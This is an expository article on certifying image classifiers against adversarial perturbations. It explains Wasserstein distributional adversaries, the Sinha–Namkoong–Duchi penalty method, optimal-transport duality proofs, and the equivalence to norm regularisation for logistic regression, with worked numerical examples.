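# Certifying classifiers against adversarial perturbations with optimal-transport duality and a Lagrangian penalty

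## Against which adversary is the classifier being certified?

Certified adversarial robustness is the branch of machine learning that seeks guarantees on how a classifier performs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. A classifier is a function, today usually a neural network, that takes an input such as an image and returns a label such as "panda". Alterations too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate network return the wrong label. Many training methods help networks resist such alterations, but most provide no bound on the damage a better attack could still do. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) derive such a bound in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. They let an adversary shift the whole distribution of the data, penalize every shift, and use optimal transport (the mathematics of moving mass as efficiently as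 possible) to compute an upper limit on the resulting loss.

Such a limit holds against one precisely described adversary, so the description has to come first.

### Adversarial examples

The loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how badly a network with parameters $\theta$ does on an input $x$ with correct label $y$. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ until the average loss over the training set is small. This does not directly control the loss at inputs that are close to the training data but not in it.

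*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could change a network's prediction arbitrarily, and introduced the term "adversarial example" for the altered image. The same altered images tended to fool networks with a different number of layers or different training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the changes as small but "intentionally worst-case". A network may handle random noise of a given size well and still fail on a pattern of the same size that an attacker has computed. The definition is still in use, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) begins with a picture of a panda and a near-identical copy that the network labels as something else.

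Most work defines a "small" perturbation by fixing a norm and a radius $\varepsilon$, and lets the attacker replace each input $x$ with any $x'$ such that $\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$. Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, call this attacker the pointwise adversary because it perturbs each example independently.

A perturbation radius means little unless the norm is specified. A bound in the maximum norm limits the change to any single pixel, while a bound in the Euclidean norm limits the square root of the summed squared changes. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 is a perturbation of size 0.1 in the maximum norm and 2.8 in the Euclidean norm. The average MNIST image has a Euclidean length of only 9.21, according to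 Sinha and colleagues, so a Euclidean radius of 2.8 allows the attacker very large changes.

### Standard adversarial training

The best-known defence against the pointwise adversary dates from 2017. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_0}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x',y)\Big],$$

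where $P_0$ is the distribution from which the data come. The inner maximisation is the attack on a given network, and the outer minimisation is the training of a network that withstands it.

Nobody has a usable formula for the inner maximum when the classifier is a deep network, so the method searches for it by projected gradient ascent. The search starts at $x$ or at a random point within $\varepsilon$ of it. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, holding $\theta$ fixed, and moves the input in a direction that raises the loss. If the input leaves the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$, the procedure moves it to the nearest point of the ball. After a set number of steps, the training algorithm updates $\theta$ using the gradient of the loss at the perturbed input instead of at $x$. "Standard adversarial training" means this procedure throughout.

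Mądry and colleagues reported more than 89% accuracy on MNIST against the strongest attacks in their test suite, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Those figures are now outdated, but the min-max problem is still the usual reference point.

### Surviving attacks and holding a certificate

If the inner maximum is small, no allowed perturbation causes a large loss. But projected gradient ascent returns the loss at only one point of the ball, which may be lower than the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the search from 100,000 random points for each of five examples. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods will not find anything much worse, but they conceded that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist. Ruling out such maxima is hard in general. Sinha and colleagues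 show that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard (no efficient algorithm is known or expected) for networks built with ReLUs, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Defences that rest only on surviving known attacks have a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a single conference, all meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients that were of little use to the attack algorithm, and new attack techniques could get around this. Standard adversarial training has fared better. Two years after the method was published, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) still counted it as an undefeated heuristic in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, but that status is empirical and a better attack could end it.

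A certificate is a computable upper bound on the worst-case loss or error, valid against every adversary within the stated budget. Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, explain that adversarial training computes a lower bound on the inner maximum, while certified defences compute an upper bound. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, note that the bounds are reversed for accuracy, where an attack gives an upper bound on the accuracy that remains and a certificate gives a lower bound. For example, if the best attack reduces a network's accuracy to 60% and a certificate guarantees 40%, the true worst-case accuracy is between 40% and 60%, but we can't tell from either number alone whether the attack is weak or the certificate is loose.

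### Moving probability mass

The adversary in Sinha and colleagues' work chooses a new distribution for the data, so setting its budget requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A very small example is enough to define this measure.

Suppose each input is a single number, and a classifier labels inputs below 10 "cat" and all others "dog". The data distribution $P_0$ has half its mass on a cat at 3 and half on a cat at 9. An adversary wants to turn $P_0$ into a distribution $P$ with half its mass at 4 and half at 10.

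A coupling of $P_0$ and $P$ is a joint distribution over starting points and destinations. It amounts to a full list of how much mass travels from where to where, such that the departures add up to $P_0$ and the arrivals to $P$. Many couplings connect the same two distributions, and three of them are enough to show how much they can differ:

| Coupling | 3 → 4 | 3 → 10 | 9 → 4 | 9 → 10 | Average squared distance |
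|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cats move up by one | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Each cat's mass splits evenly | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 19 |
| The cats cross over | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 37 |

The transport cost $c(z, z_0)$ is the price of moving a data point from $z_0$ to $z$, in this case the squared distance. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost under the cheapest coupling:

$$W_c(P,P_0)=\inf_{M\in\Pi(P,P_0)}\mathbb{E}_M[c(Z,Z_0)],$$

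where $\Pi(P,P_0)$ is the set of all couplings. In the example it is 1.

Many authors define a distance of order $p$. They use the distance raised to the power $p$ as the transport cost, minimize the average cost over couplings, and take the $p$-th root, which returns the result to units of distance. A higher order gives long journeys more weight. Suppose the adversary instead moves both cats to 10. Only one coupling can do that, and its journeys have lengths 7 and 1. The distance of order 1 is their average, $W_1=4$, and the distance of order 2 is $W_2=\sqrt{(49+1)/2}=5$. As $p$ grows, the distance approaches the length of the longest journey, so $W_\infty=7$. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) give the general statement that $W_\infty$ is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when some coupling moves no mass farther than $\varepsilon$, apart from events of probability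 zero.

A Wasserstein ball around $P_0$ is the set of all distributions that the adversary can reach within a given transport budget. It includes distributions on inputs that never occurred in the data, which is why Sinha and colleagues prefer it to a ball defined by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ. A Kullback–Leibler ball around the two cats would contain only distributions that put different weights on 3 and 9, so none of them would include an input at 10.

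One more ingredient keeps the adversary honest about labels. A data point is a pair $z=(x,y)$, and the usual cost for classification is

$$c\big((x,y),(x_0,y_0)\big)=\|x-x_0\|_2^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y_0\}.$$

Without the second term, the adversary could relabel the cat at 9 as a dog at zero transport cost, raising the loss without changing the input. The second term assigns infinite cost to any coupling that moves mass from one label to another, so every distribution in the ball has the same share of cats and dogs as $P_0$. The label also stays the same however far the input moves, so a cat moved to 10 still counts as a cat. This convention is reasonable for imperceptible changes to an image but becomes doubtful for large ones.

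This literature also uses Wasserstein distances in a second, different way. Wong and colleagues apply the distance within a single image, treating pixel brightness as the mass, so the distance grows as brightness moves farther across the picture. Shifting a six-pixel image one pixel to the right is a small change by this measure but a large one in the maximum norm, and the reverse is true of turning all six pixels slightly greyer. With a radius equivalent to moving 10% of an image's mass by one pixel, their attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 94.7% to 3%. Their adversary is still pointwise, with a separate limit for each image, and they distinguish it from that of Sinha and colleagues, which transports the data distribution.

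### The two adversaries side by side

The pointwise adversary may move every input by at most a fixed distance $\varepsilon$. The distributional adversary may move the data distribution anywhere within a transport budget $\rho$, so that only the average cost of the moves has a limit. For a classifier with parameters $\theta$ the losses they can cause are, respectively,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x',y)\Big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;x,y)].$$

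The radius $\varepsilon$ is a distance and the budget $\rho$ is an average cost, so one must be converted before they can be compared. For the squared Euclidean cost, the conversion is $\rho=\varepsilon^2$, because $W_c\le\rho$ is then equivalent to $W_2\le\varepsilon$. Sinha and colleagues use this conversion in their experiments when they set the radius for rival training methods to the square root of the average transport cost of their own method's perturbations.

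A distributional adversary can cause more errors than a pointwise one at the same $\varepsilon$. Suppose both attack the cat-and-dog classifier with $\varepsilon=5$, hence $\rho=25$. The pointwise adversary can push the cat at 9 across the boundary, but it can move the cat at 3 only as far as 8, so the error is 50%. The distributional adversary moves both cats across, with squared distances of 1 and 49. These average exactly 25, so the attack is allowed and the error is 100%. Bai and colleagues give the same intuition for images, where the attacker perturbs those close to the decision boundary less so that it can perturb those farther away more.

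Staib and Jegelka proved that the ordering is general. For any fixed classifier and any order $p$, the distributional adversary with radius $\varepsilon$ causes at least as much expected loss as the pointwise adversary with the same radius. The argument is short. Whatever the pointwise adversary does, each input travels at most $\varepsilon$, so the average of the distances raised to the power $p$ is at most $\varepsilon^p$. The resulting distribution therefore lies inside the Wasserstein ball, where the distributional adversary could have picked it too. At $p=\infty$ the two coincide, because a limit on the longest journey is a limit on every journey. (Pydi and Jog show that the equality needs some technical conditions on measurability, which they grant may be harmless to ignore in applied work.)

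The order is a separate choice from the norm that measures a single move. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) combines order 2 across images with the maximum norm within each image, whereas Sinha and colleagues train with the Euclidean norm. Both adversaries are distributional, but at the same radius the maximum-norm one is stronger, because the maximum norm of a change is never larger than its Euclidean norm. A guarantee against the maximum-norm adversary therefore also holds against the Euclidean one, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

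An upper bound on the loss under the distributional adversary with budget $\rho=\varepsilon^2$ also holds against the pointwise adversary with radius $\varepsilon$. However, it may be far too pessimistic for someone concerned only with the pointwise adversary. In the example, no valid certificate against the distributional adversary could put the error below 100%, although the pointwise adversary can cause only 50% error. Certifying against the distributional adversary does have a computational advantage, because optimal-transport duality replaces the search over the infinitely many distributions in a Wasserstein ball with a penalised search around each data point, which is tractable for smooth losses and small budgets.

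## How does duality turn a search over distributions into a search around single points?

The unknown in the distributional adversary's problem is a whole distribution. Duality replaces this problem with one whose only unknown is a number, the penalty $\gamma\ge 0$. The penalty is the price that the adversary pays per unit of transport cost, so a larger $\gamma$ means a weaker adversary. For a data point $z_0$, Sinha and colleagues define the robust surrogate

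$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\},$$

where sup is the least upper bound, equal to the maximum if some point $z$ attains it. The surrogate is the most that an adversary can gain by moving $z_0$, net of the price of the move. Staying put is free, so the surrogate is never below the ordinary loss at $z_0$.

For a fixed classifier and any budget $\rho>0$, the duality theorem is

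$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z_0)]\Big\}.$$

The only distribution on the right-hand side is $P_0$. If $P_0$ is a finite data set, the expectation is an average over data points, and each point has its own separate search for the best $z$. A companion identity holds when $\gamma$ is fixed and the adversary has no hard budget:

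$$\sup_{P}\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]-\gamma W_c(P,P_0)\big\}=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z_0)].$$

The two cats from the previous section (half the mass at 3, half at 9, errors from 10 upwards) make a quick check. Let the loss be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let the budget be $\rho=4$. Crossing the boundary costs 1 for the cat at 9 and 49 for the cat at 3, so their surrogates are $\max(0,1-\gamma)$ and $\max(0,1-49\gamma)$. The dual objective is

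$$4\gamma+\tfrac12\max(0,1-\gamma)+\tfrac12\max(0,1-49\gamma),$$

which is smallest at $\gamma=1/49$, where it equals $4/7$, or about 57%. The direct calculation agrees. Moving all the mass at 9 uses 0.5 of the budget, and the remaining 3.5 pays for moving $3.5/49=1/14$ of the total mass from 3. The error is $1/2+1/14=4/7$.

### The upper bound, line by line

The right-hand side is never smaller than the left, and this half of the theorem has a very short proof. Take any distribution $P$ within the budget, together with a coupling $M$ of $P$ and $P_0$ whose average cost is at most $\rho$. (If no coupling attains the lowest cost, one that comes arbitrarily close will do.) Then for any $\gamma\ge0$,

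$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]&=\mathbb{E}_M[\ell(\theta;Z)]\\
&=\mathbb{E}_M[\ell(\theta;Z)-\gamma c(Z,Z_0)]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_M[c(Z,Z_0)]\\
&\le\mathbb{E}_M[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z_0)]+\gamma\rho\\
&=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z_0)]+\gamma\rho.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the destinations $Z$ have distribution $P$ under the coupling. The second adds and subtracts the same term. The third holds because the surrogate is, by definition, at least as large as the net gain from any particular move, and because the coupling stays within budget. The last line holds because the starting points $Z_0$ have distribution $P_0$.

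Since $P$ and $\gamma$ were arbitrary, every penalty gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, although a badly chosen $\gamma$ makes the bound loose. The argument doesn't require convexity or smoothness, but it does require the exact value of the surrogate. If the search stops at a local maximum that isn't global, it underestimates the surrogate, and the bound may fail.

Only the third line can introduce a gap, and it does so if some mass moves to a point that does not attain the surrogate, or if the adversary leaves part of the budget unused while $\gamma$ is positive. In *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) prove that a coupling and a penalty are both optimal, with equal values, exactly when neither happens.

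### Why no gap remains

The harder half says that the best choice of $\gamma$ makes the bound exact. The shortest general proof is due to Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They treat the worst-case loss as a function of the budget,

$$\mathcal{L}(\rho)=\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)],$$

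and begin by showing that this function is concave. Suppose one attack spends $\rho_1$ on average and another spends $\rho_2$. The adversary can apply the first to half of the mass at every data point and the second to the other half. The mixture costs $(\rho_1+\rho_2)/2$ and causes the average of the two losses. The worst case at the midpoint budget is therefore at least the average of the worst cases at $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. Other proportions work the same way.

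A concave curve is the lower envelope of the straight lines that lie on or above it. Among the lines with slope $\gamma$, the lowest one that stays above $\mathcal{L}$ has intercept

$$G(\gamma)=\sup_{\rho\ge0}\{\mathcal{L}(\rho)-\gamma\rho\},$$

so $\mathcal{L}(\rho)=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\{\gamma\rho+G(\gamma)\}$ for every $\rho>0$. (This is the Legendre transform, applied twice.) What remains is to show that the intercept is the average robust surrogate:

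$$\begin{aligned}
G(\gamma)&=\sup_P\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]-\gamma W_c(P,P_0)\big\}\\
&=\sup_{M}\mathbb{E}_M\big[\ell(\theta;Z)-\gamma c(Z,Z_0)\big]\\
&=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z_0)].
\end{aligned}$$

The first equality holds because the smallest budget that admits a given $P$ is the distance from $P$ to $P_0$. The second holds because the Wasserstein distance is an infimum over couplings, and subtracting an infimum is the same as adding the supremum of the negated quantity. This leaves one supremum over all joint distributions $M$ whose starting points follow $P_0$, with no condition on where the mass ends up. Since the destination of one data point no longer constrains that of another, the adversary can choose the best destination for each point separately. This gives the third equality, which turns the search over distributions into a search around single points.

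Zhang and colleagues call the third equality the interchangeability principle and prove that the dual formula holds for all positive budgets if and only if the principle holds for all positive penalties. The principle can fail only when no measurable rule picks a near-best destination for every starting point. It always holds on a finite data set, because the rule is then just a list of one destination for each data point.

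Under the pointwise adversary, the classifier's error on the two cats jumps from 0 to 50% when the radius reaches 1 and to 100% when it reaches 7. A penalty cannot reproduce this step function because it is not concave. The error under the distributional adversary rises in straight segments with decreasing slope, because a limit on the average transport cost lets the adversary mix attacks.

Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, take a more constructive route and build the attack that closes the gap. In the simplest case every data point $z_0$ has a single maximiser $z^*_\gamma(z_0)$. A small increase in $\gamma$ lowers the surrogate at $z_0$ in proportion to the cost of the move, so the derivative of the dual objective with respect to $\gamma$ is

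$$\rho-\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[c(z^*_\gamma(Z_0),Z_0)\big].$$

This derivative is zero at a minimum with $\gamma>0$, so the average transport cost of moving every data point to its maximiser is exactly $\rho$. The resulting distribution is inside the ball, and its expected loss equals the dual value. If some points have several maximisers, the derivative can jump from negative to positive without passing through zero. Gao and Kleywegt then mix the nearest and farthest maximisers in the proportion that makes the average transport cost equal $\rho$. Where no maximiser exists, they use points that nearly attain the supremum defining the surrogate and take a limit.

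Blanchet and Murthy had published their own proof a few days earlier, in April 2016. They wanted bounds on quantities such as an insurer's probability of ruin, where a "data point" is the entire path of a random process, so they needed a theorem that also covers infinite-dimensional spaces. Their proof is longer and uses convex duality on spaces of functions, whereas Zhang and colleagues need convex duality only for functions of one variable.

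### Conditions on the loss and the cost

Some earlier duality results covered too few losses to be very useful for neural networks. According to Zhang and colleagues, the theorem in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) assumes a loss built from concave pieces, a norm as the transport cost and a finite sample as $P_0$. None of the four versions below assumes that the loss is convex or concave.

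| Version | Transport cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | continuous and finite | continuous |
| Blanchet and Murthy | lower semicontinuous, and zero only if nothing moves | upper semicontinuous, with a finite average under $P_0$ |
| Gao and Kleywegt | a distance raised to a power $p\ge1$ | upper semicontinuous |
| Zhang and colleagues | measurable, zero if nothing moves, infinite values allowed | measurable, with an average above $-\infty$ under $P_0$ |

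An upper semicontinuous function may jump if it takes the higher value at the jump. The error in the cat example meets this condition because the classifier is already wrong at 10. If it were wrong only above 10, the adversary could get arbitrarily close to the same error rate with the same budget, but no destination would be the best one. Zhang and colleagues' version covers that case too. It also covers the usual cost for classification, which is infinite when a label changes and so violates the continuity condition in Sinha and colleagues' proposition. Sinha and colleagues treat labels separately, with minor changes to the surrogate.

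The theorem leaves out $\rho=0$ because the dual formula can fail there. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, all the data is at 0, the transport cost is $|z-z_0|$, and the loss is 0 at the origin and 1 everywhere else. The worst-case loss is 0 when the adversary has no budget, but any positive budget lets the adversary move all the mass slightly and cause a loss of 1. The dual formula gives 1 even at $\rho=0$.

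Both sides of the duality can also be infinite. This happens when the loss outgrows the transport cost. Take data at 0, the loss $z^4$, the squared cost and a budget of 0.01. Sending one millionth of the mass to 100 uses the whole budget and gives an expected loss of $10^{-6}\times100^4=100$. A smaller share sent farther does even more damage, with no upper limit. Gao and Kleywegt measure the danger with a growth rate,

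$$\kappa=\limsup_{d(z,z_0)\to\infty}\frac{\ell(\theta;z)-\ell(\theta;z_0)}{d(z,z_0)^p},$$

where $d$ is the distance and $d^p$ the transport cost. If $\kappa$ is infinite, the worst-case loss is infinite for every positive budget. If $\kappa$ is finite, the surrogate is infinite for every penalty below $\kappa$, so the best penalty is at least $\kappa$. They suggest using this when choosing the order $p$: a higher order makes long journeys more expensive and can turn an infinite answer into a finite one. Zhang and colleagues give an example from finance, where the worst-case variance of a portfolio's loss is infinite at every order below 2 and finite at order 2.

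Image classifiers rarely have this problem. Pixel values are bounded, so probability mass can move only a limited distance. Even without that bound, the cross-entropy of a network whose outputs have a bounded slope grows at most linearly with distance, so the squared transport cost eventually exceeds it.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces the single growth rate with a curve showing how much the loss can rise within each distance of a data point. The smallest concave function above the highest of these curves, with distance converted to transport cost, is an upper bound on the increase in loss. This bound requires neither convexity nor a limit on the slope. However, one vulnerable data point can determine the whole bound. For the two cats at $\rho=4$, Chu's upper bound is 100% and the matching lower bound is about 54%, while the exact dual value is 57%.

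### What the worst-case distribution looks like

At a fixed penalty, the worst-case distribution comes from moving all of each data point's mass to a maximiser of that point's surrogate problem. If there are several maximisers, any of them will do.

A hard budget can force the adversary to split a point's mass, as the cat example shows. At $\rho=4$ the optimal penalty is $1/49$. With this penalty, moving the cat at 3 across the boundary gains 1 but is also penalized by 1, so moving it and leaving it alone are equally good. Moving all of the cat's mass would exceed the budget, and moving none would leave some of the budget unused, so the adversary moves one seventh of the mass to 10 and leaves the rest at 3.

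Gao and Kleywegt prove that whenever a worst-case distribution exists for a data set of $N$ points, there is one in which at most one data point splits between two destinations and all the others move whole. This follows from a standard fact about linear programs. Once the candidate destinations are known, choosing how much mass goes to each is a linear program with a single shared constraint, and such a program has an optimal solution with at most one fractional choice.

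When the loss is the classification error, the adversary starts with the points that have the lowest transport cost to a misclassification. Blanchet and Murthy show that it moves every correctly classified point for which this cost is below $1/\gamma$, leaves every point for which it is higher, and splits mass only where it is exactly $1/\gamma$. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as a fractional knapsack problem and points out that existing attacks assign all of a data point's mass to one attack point. In a test set of 10,000 images, splitting one image's mass changes the error by at most 0.01 percentage points, so the choice of which images to move matters much more than the split.

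If the budget is large enough to move all the mass to the highest point of the loss, the optimal penalty is zero and a larger budget doesn't increase the worst-case expected loss. For the cats, this happens above $\rho=25$.

Sometimes no worst-case distribution exists, even though the worst-case loss is finite. In one of Gao and Kleywegt's examples, all the data lie at 0, the cost is the plain distance, and the loss is zero up to some threshold and then rises with slope 1. If the threshold and the budget are both 1, sending 1% of the mass to 100 gives an expected loss of 0.99, and sending 0.1% to 1,000 gives 0.999. The dual value is 1, but no distribution reaches it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn construct a similar case, in which a sequence of two-point distributions approaches the worst case without attaining it. In Euclidean space, a worst-case distribution does exist if the optimal penalty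 is strictly greater than the growth rate $\kappa$. With a squared cost and a loss that grows at most linearly, $\kappa$ is zero, so any positive optimal penalty is enough.

### A linear loss

Let each input be a single number $z$, let the loss be $az$ for some slope $a$, and let the cost be $(z-z_0)^2$. To find the surrogate, maximise $az-\gamma(z-z_0)^2$ over $z$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $z-z_0=a/(2\gamma)$, so every data point shifts by the same amount, and

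$$\phi_\gamma(z_0)=az_0+\frac{a^2}{4\gamma}.$$

The surrogate adds $a^2/(4\gamma)$ to the loss wherever the data point lies. The dual problem is then to minimise $\gamma\rho+a^2/(4\gamma)$, on top of the ordinary average loss. The minimum is at

$$\gamma=\frac{|a|}{2\sqrt{\rho}},$$

and the worst-case increase in loss is $|a|\sqrt\rho$. (The dual has here become the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the slope, which is an instance of regularisation.)

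With $a=3$ and $\rho=0.04$, the best penalty is $3/(2\times0.2)=7.5$. The term $\gamma\rho$ and the surrogate each contribute 0.3, for a total increase of 0.6. A direct check gives the same answer. The adversary shifts every point by $3/15=0.2$, which makes the average squared shift $0.2^2=0.04$ and raises the loss by $3\times0.2=0.6$. Shifting points by different amounts cannot raise the average loss further, because the average shift cannot exceed the square root of the average squared shift.

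### Fixing the penalty in advance

Sinha and colleagues fix the penalty $\gamma$ before training instead of prescribing a budget and solving for the best $\gamma$. They do this because, for a smooth loss and a large enough penalty, the inner maximisation is strongly concave and gradient ascent solves it reliably. A prescribed budget might require a penalty too small to make the maximisation strongly concave.

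The budget then becomes an outcome of the run. After the inner maximisation, the average transport cost of the perturbations is the achieved robustness $\hat\rho$. This is what happens to the linear loss with $a=3$ at four different penalties:

| Penalty $\gamma$ | Shift of each point | Achieved robustness $\hat\rho$ | Worst-case increase at budget $\hat\rho$ | Upper bound on the increase at budget 0.04 |
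|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 7.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

Every number in the last column is a valid bound on the true increase of 0.6, but only the penalty that matches the budget gives exactly 0.6.

The same penalty corresponds to different budgets for different classifiers, so two classifiers trained with the same $\gamma$ may have faced adversaries of different strengths. At $\gamma=7.5$, a slope of 1 gives $\hat\rho$ of about 0.004, a slope of 3 gives 0.04, and a slope of 6 gives 0.16. The adversary moves farther where the loss is steeper, so its effective budget changes as the classifier changes during training. The budget also depends on the units of the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten has the same effect on the attack as dividing $\gamma$ by ten, even though the classifier's predictions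 stay the same.

There may be budgets that no penalty produces. For the two cats, any penalty below $1/49$ moves both across the boundary, at an average transport cost of 25, and any penalty between $1/49$ and 1 moves only the nearer one, at an average of 0.5. If a data point's mass cannot be split, no penalty produces an achieved robustness of 4. This cannot happen when the inner problem is strongly concave, because each maximiser is then unique and moves continuously as $\gamma$ changes.

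A classifier that minimises the penalised objective at some $\gamma$ also need not be the best classifier at the level of robustness it achieves. Suppose that only two classifiers are available, both with linear losses. Classifier A has an average loss of 0 and a slope of 3, while classifier B has an average loss of 0.3 and a slope of 1. At $\gamma=7.5$ the penalised objective is 0.30 for A and about 0.33 for B, so training selects A, with $\hat\rho=0.04$. But at a budget of 0.04 the worst-case loss is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. Training misses this because the best penalty for B at this budget is 2.5, far from the 7.5 used.

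If the loss is convex in the parameters $\theta$, the set of allowed parameters is convex, and the maximisers are unique, then a minimiser of the penalised objective also minimises the worst-case loss at its own achieved robustness $\hat\rho$. Neural network losses are not convex in the parameters, so a trained network whose $\hat\rho$ matches a particular budget may not be the best network for that budget. Finding the best one would require training at several penalties and comparing the worst-case losses at that budget.

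## When does the dual amount to an ordinary regulariser?

A regulariser is an extra term in the training loss that discourages complicated models, usually a multiple of a norm of the weights. The linear loss at the end of the previous derivation produced one, because its worst case was the ordinary loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the size of the slope. The dual also reduces to a regularised loss exactly for a family of linear models, and approximately for any smooth loss when the budget is small. In the exact cases, training against the distributional adversary needs no inner maximisation.

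The link between robustness and regularisation predates the use of Wasserstein balls. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) traces it to El Ghaoui and Lebret, who showed that least squares with worst-case perturbations of the data amounts to Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises the size of the weights. For Wasserstein balls, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved an equivalence with regularisation for piecewise-linear convex losses, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and co-workers for logistic regression, and Blanchet, Kang and Murthy for linear regression and support vector machines. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) derives several of these results from one theorem about order-1 balls.

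### Logistic regression in full

Let the label $y$ be $-1$ or $+1$, and let the classifier predict the sign of $w\cdot x$ for a weight vector $w$. The margin $m=y\,(w\cdot x)$ is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The transport cost is the Euclidean distance between inputs if the label stays the same, and infinite if it changes. Since the cost uses the distance, not its square, the budget and the radius are the same number $\varepsilon$.

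The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is $-1/(1+e^{m})$, which lies between $-1$ and 0. A move from $x_0$ to $x$ changes the margin by at most $\|w\|_2\|x-x_0\|_2$, so

$$\ell(w;x,y)-\ell(w;x_0,y)\le\|w\|_2\,\|x-x_0\|_2 .$$

If $\gamma\ge\|w\|_2$, no move gains more than it costs, and the robust surrogate equals the ordinary loss. If $\gamma<\|w\|_2$, the adversary can move the input a distance $t$ in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. The margin falls from $m_0$ to $m_0-t\|w\|_2$, and because $\log(1+e^{-m})$ always exceeds $-m$, the loss minus the transport charge is at least

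$$t\,(\|w\|_2-\gamma)-m_0 .$$

This grows without limit in $t$, so the surrogate is infinite. Only penalties of at least $\|w\|_2$ are worth considering, and the dual becomes

$$\sup_{P:\,W_1(P,P_0)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\min_{\gamma\ge\|w\|_2}\big\{\gamma\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell]\big\}=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell]+\varepsilon\|w\|_2 .$$

Distributionally robust logistic regression is therefore ordinary logistic regression with a norm penalty, and the radius is the weight on the penalty.

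The proof used only the facts that the slope of the loss never exceeds 1 in size and that it approaches 1 in size far away. The theorem of Gao and colleagues covers any loss of this kind, convex or not, including the hinge loss of support vector machines. Their stated condition requires the slope to approach its limit in both directions. The logistic loss does so only as the margin goes to minus infinity, but one direction is enough for the argument above. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) gives further sufficient conditions, using a weaker version of the bounded-slope property.

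The norm in the penalty is the dual of the norm in the transport cost. This dual norm, $\|w\|_*$, is the largest value of $w\cdot u$ over all moves $u$ of length 1 in the transport cost's norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If the cost uses the maximum norm, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the Lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to exactly zero.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues recover the classical regularisers only in the limit where the transport cost of changing a label goes to infinity. Gao and colleagues point out that the equivalence fails when this cost is finite, although the problem can still reduce to a convex program. For regression with absolute errors, where the adversary may shift outputs at the same transport cost as inputs, the penalty is $\varepsilon\max(\|w\|_*,1)$. The 1 appears because shifting an output by one unit changes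 the error by up to one unit even if all the weights are zero.

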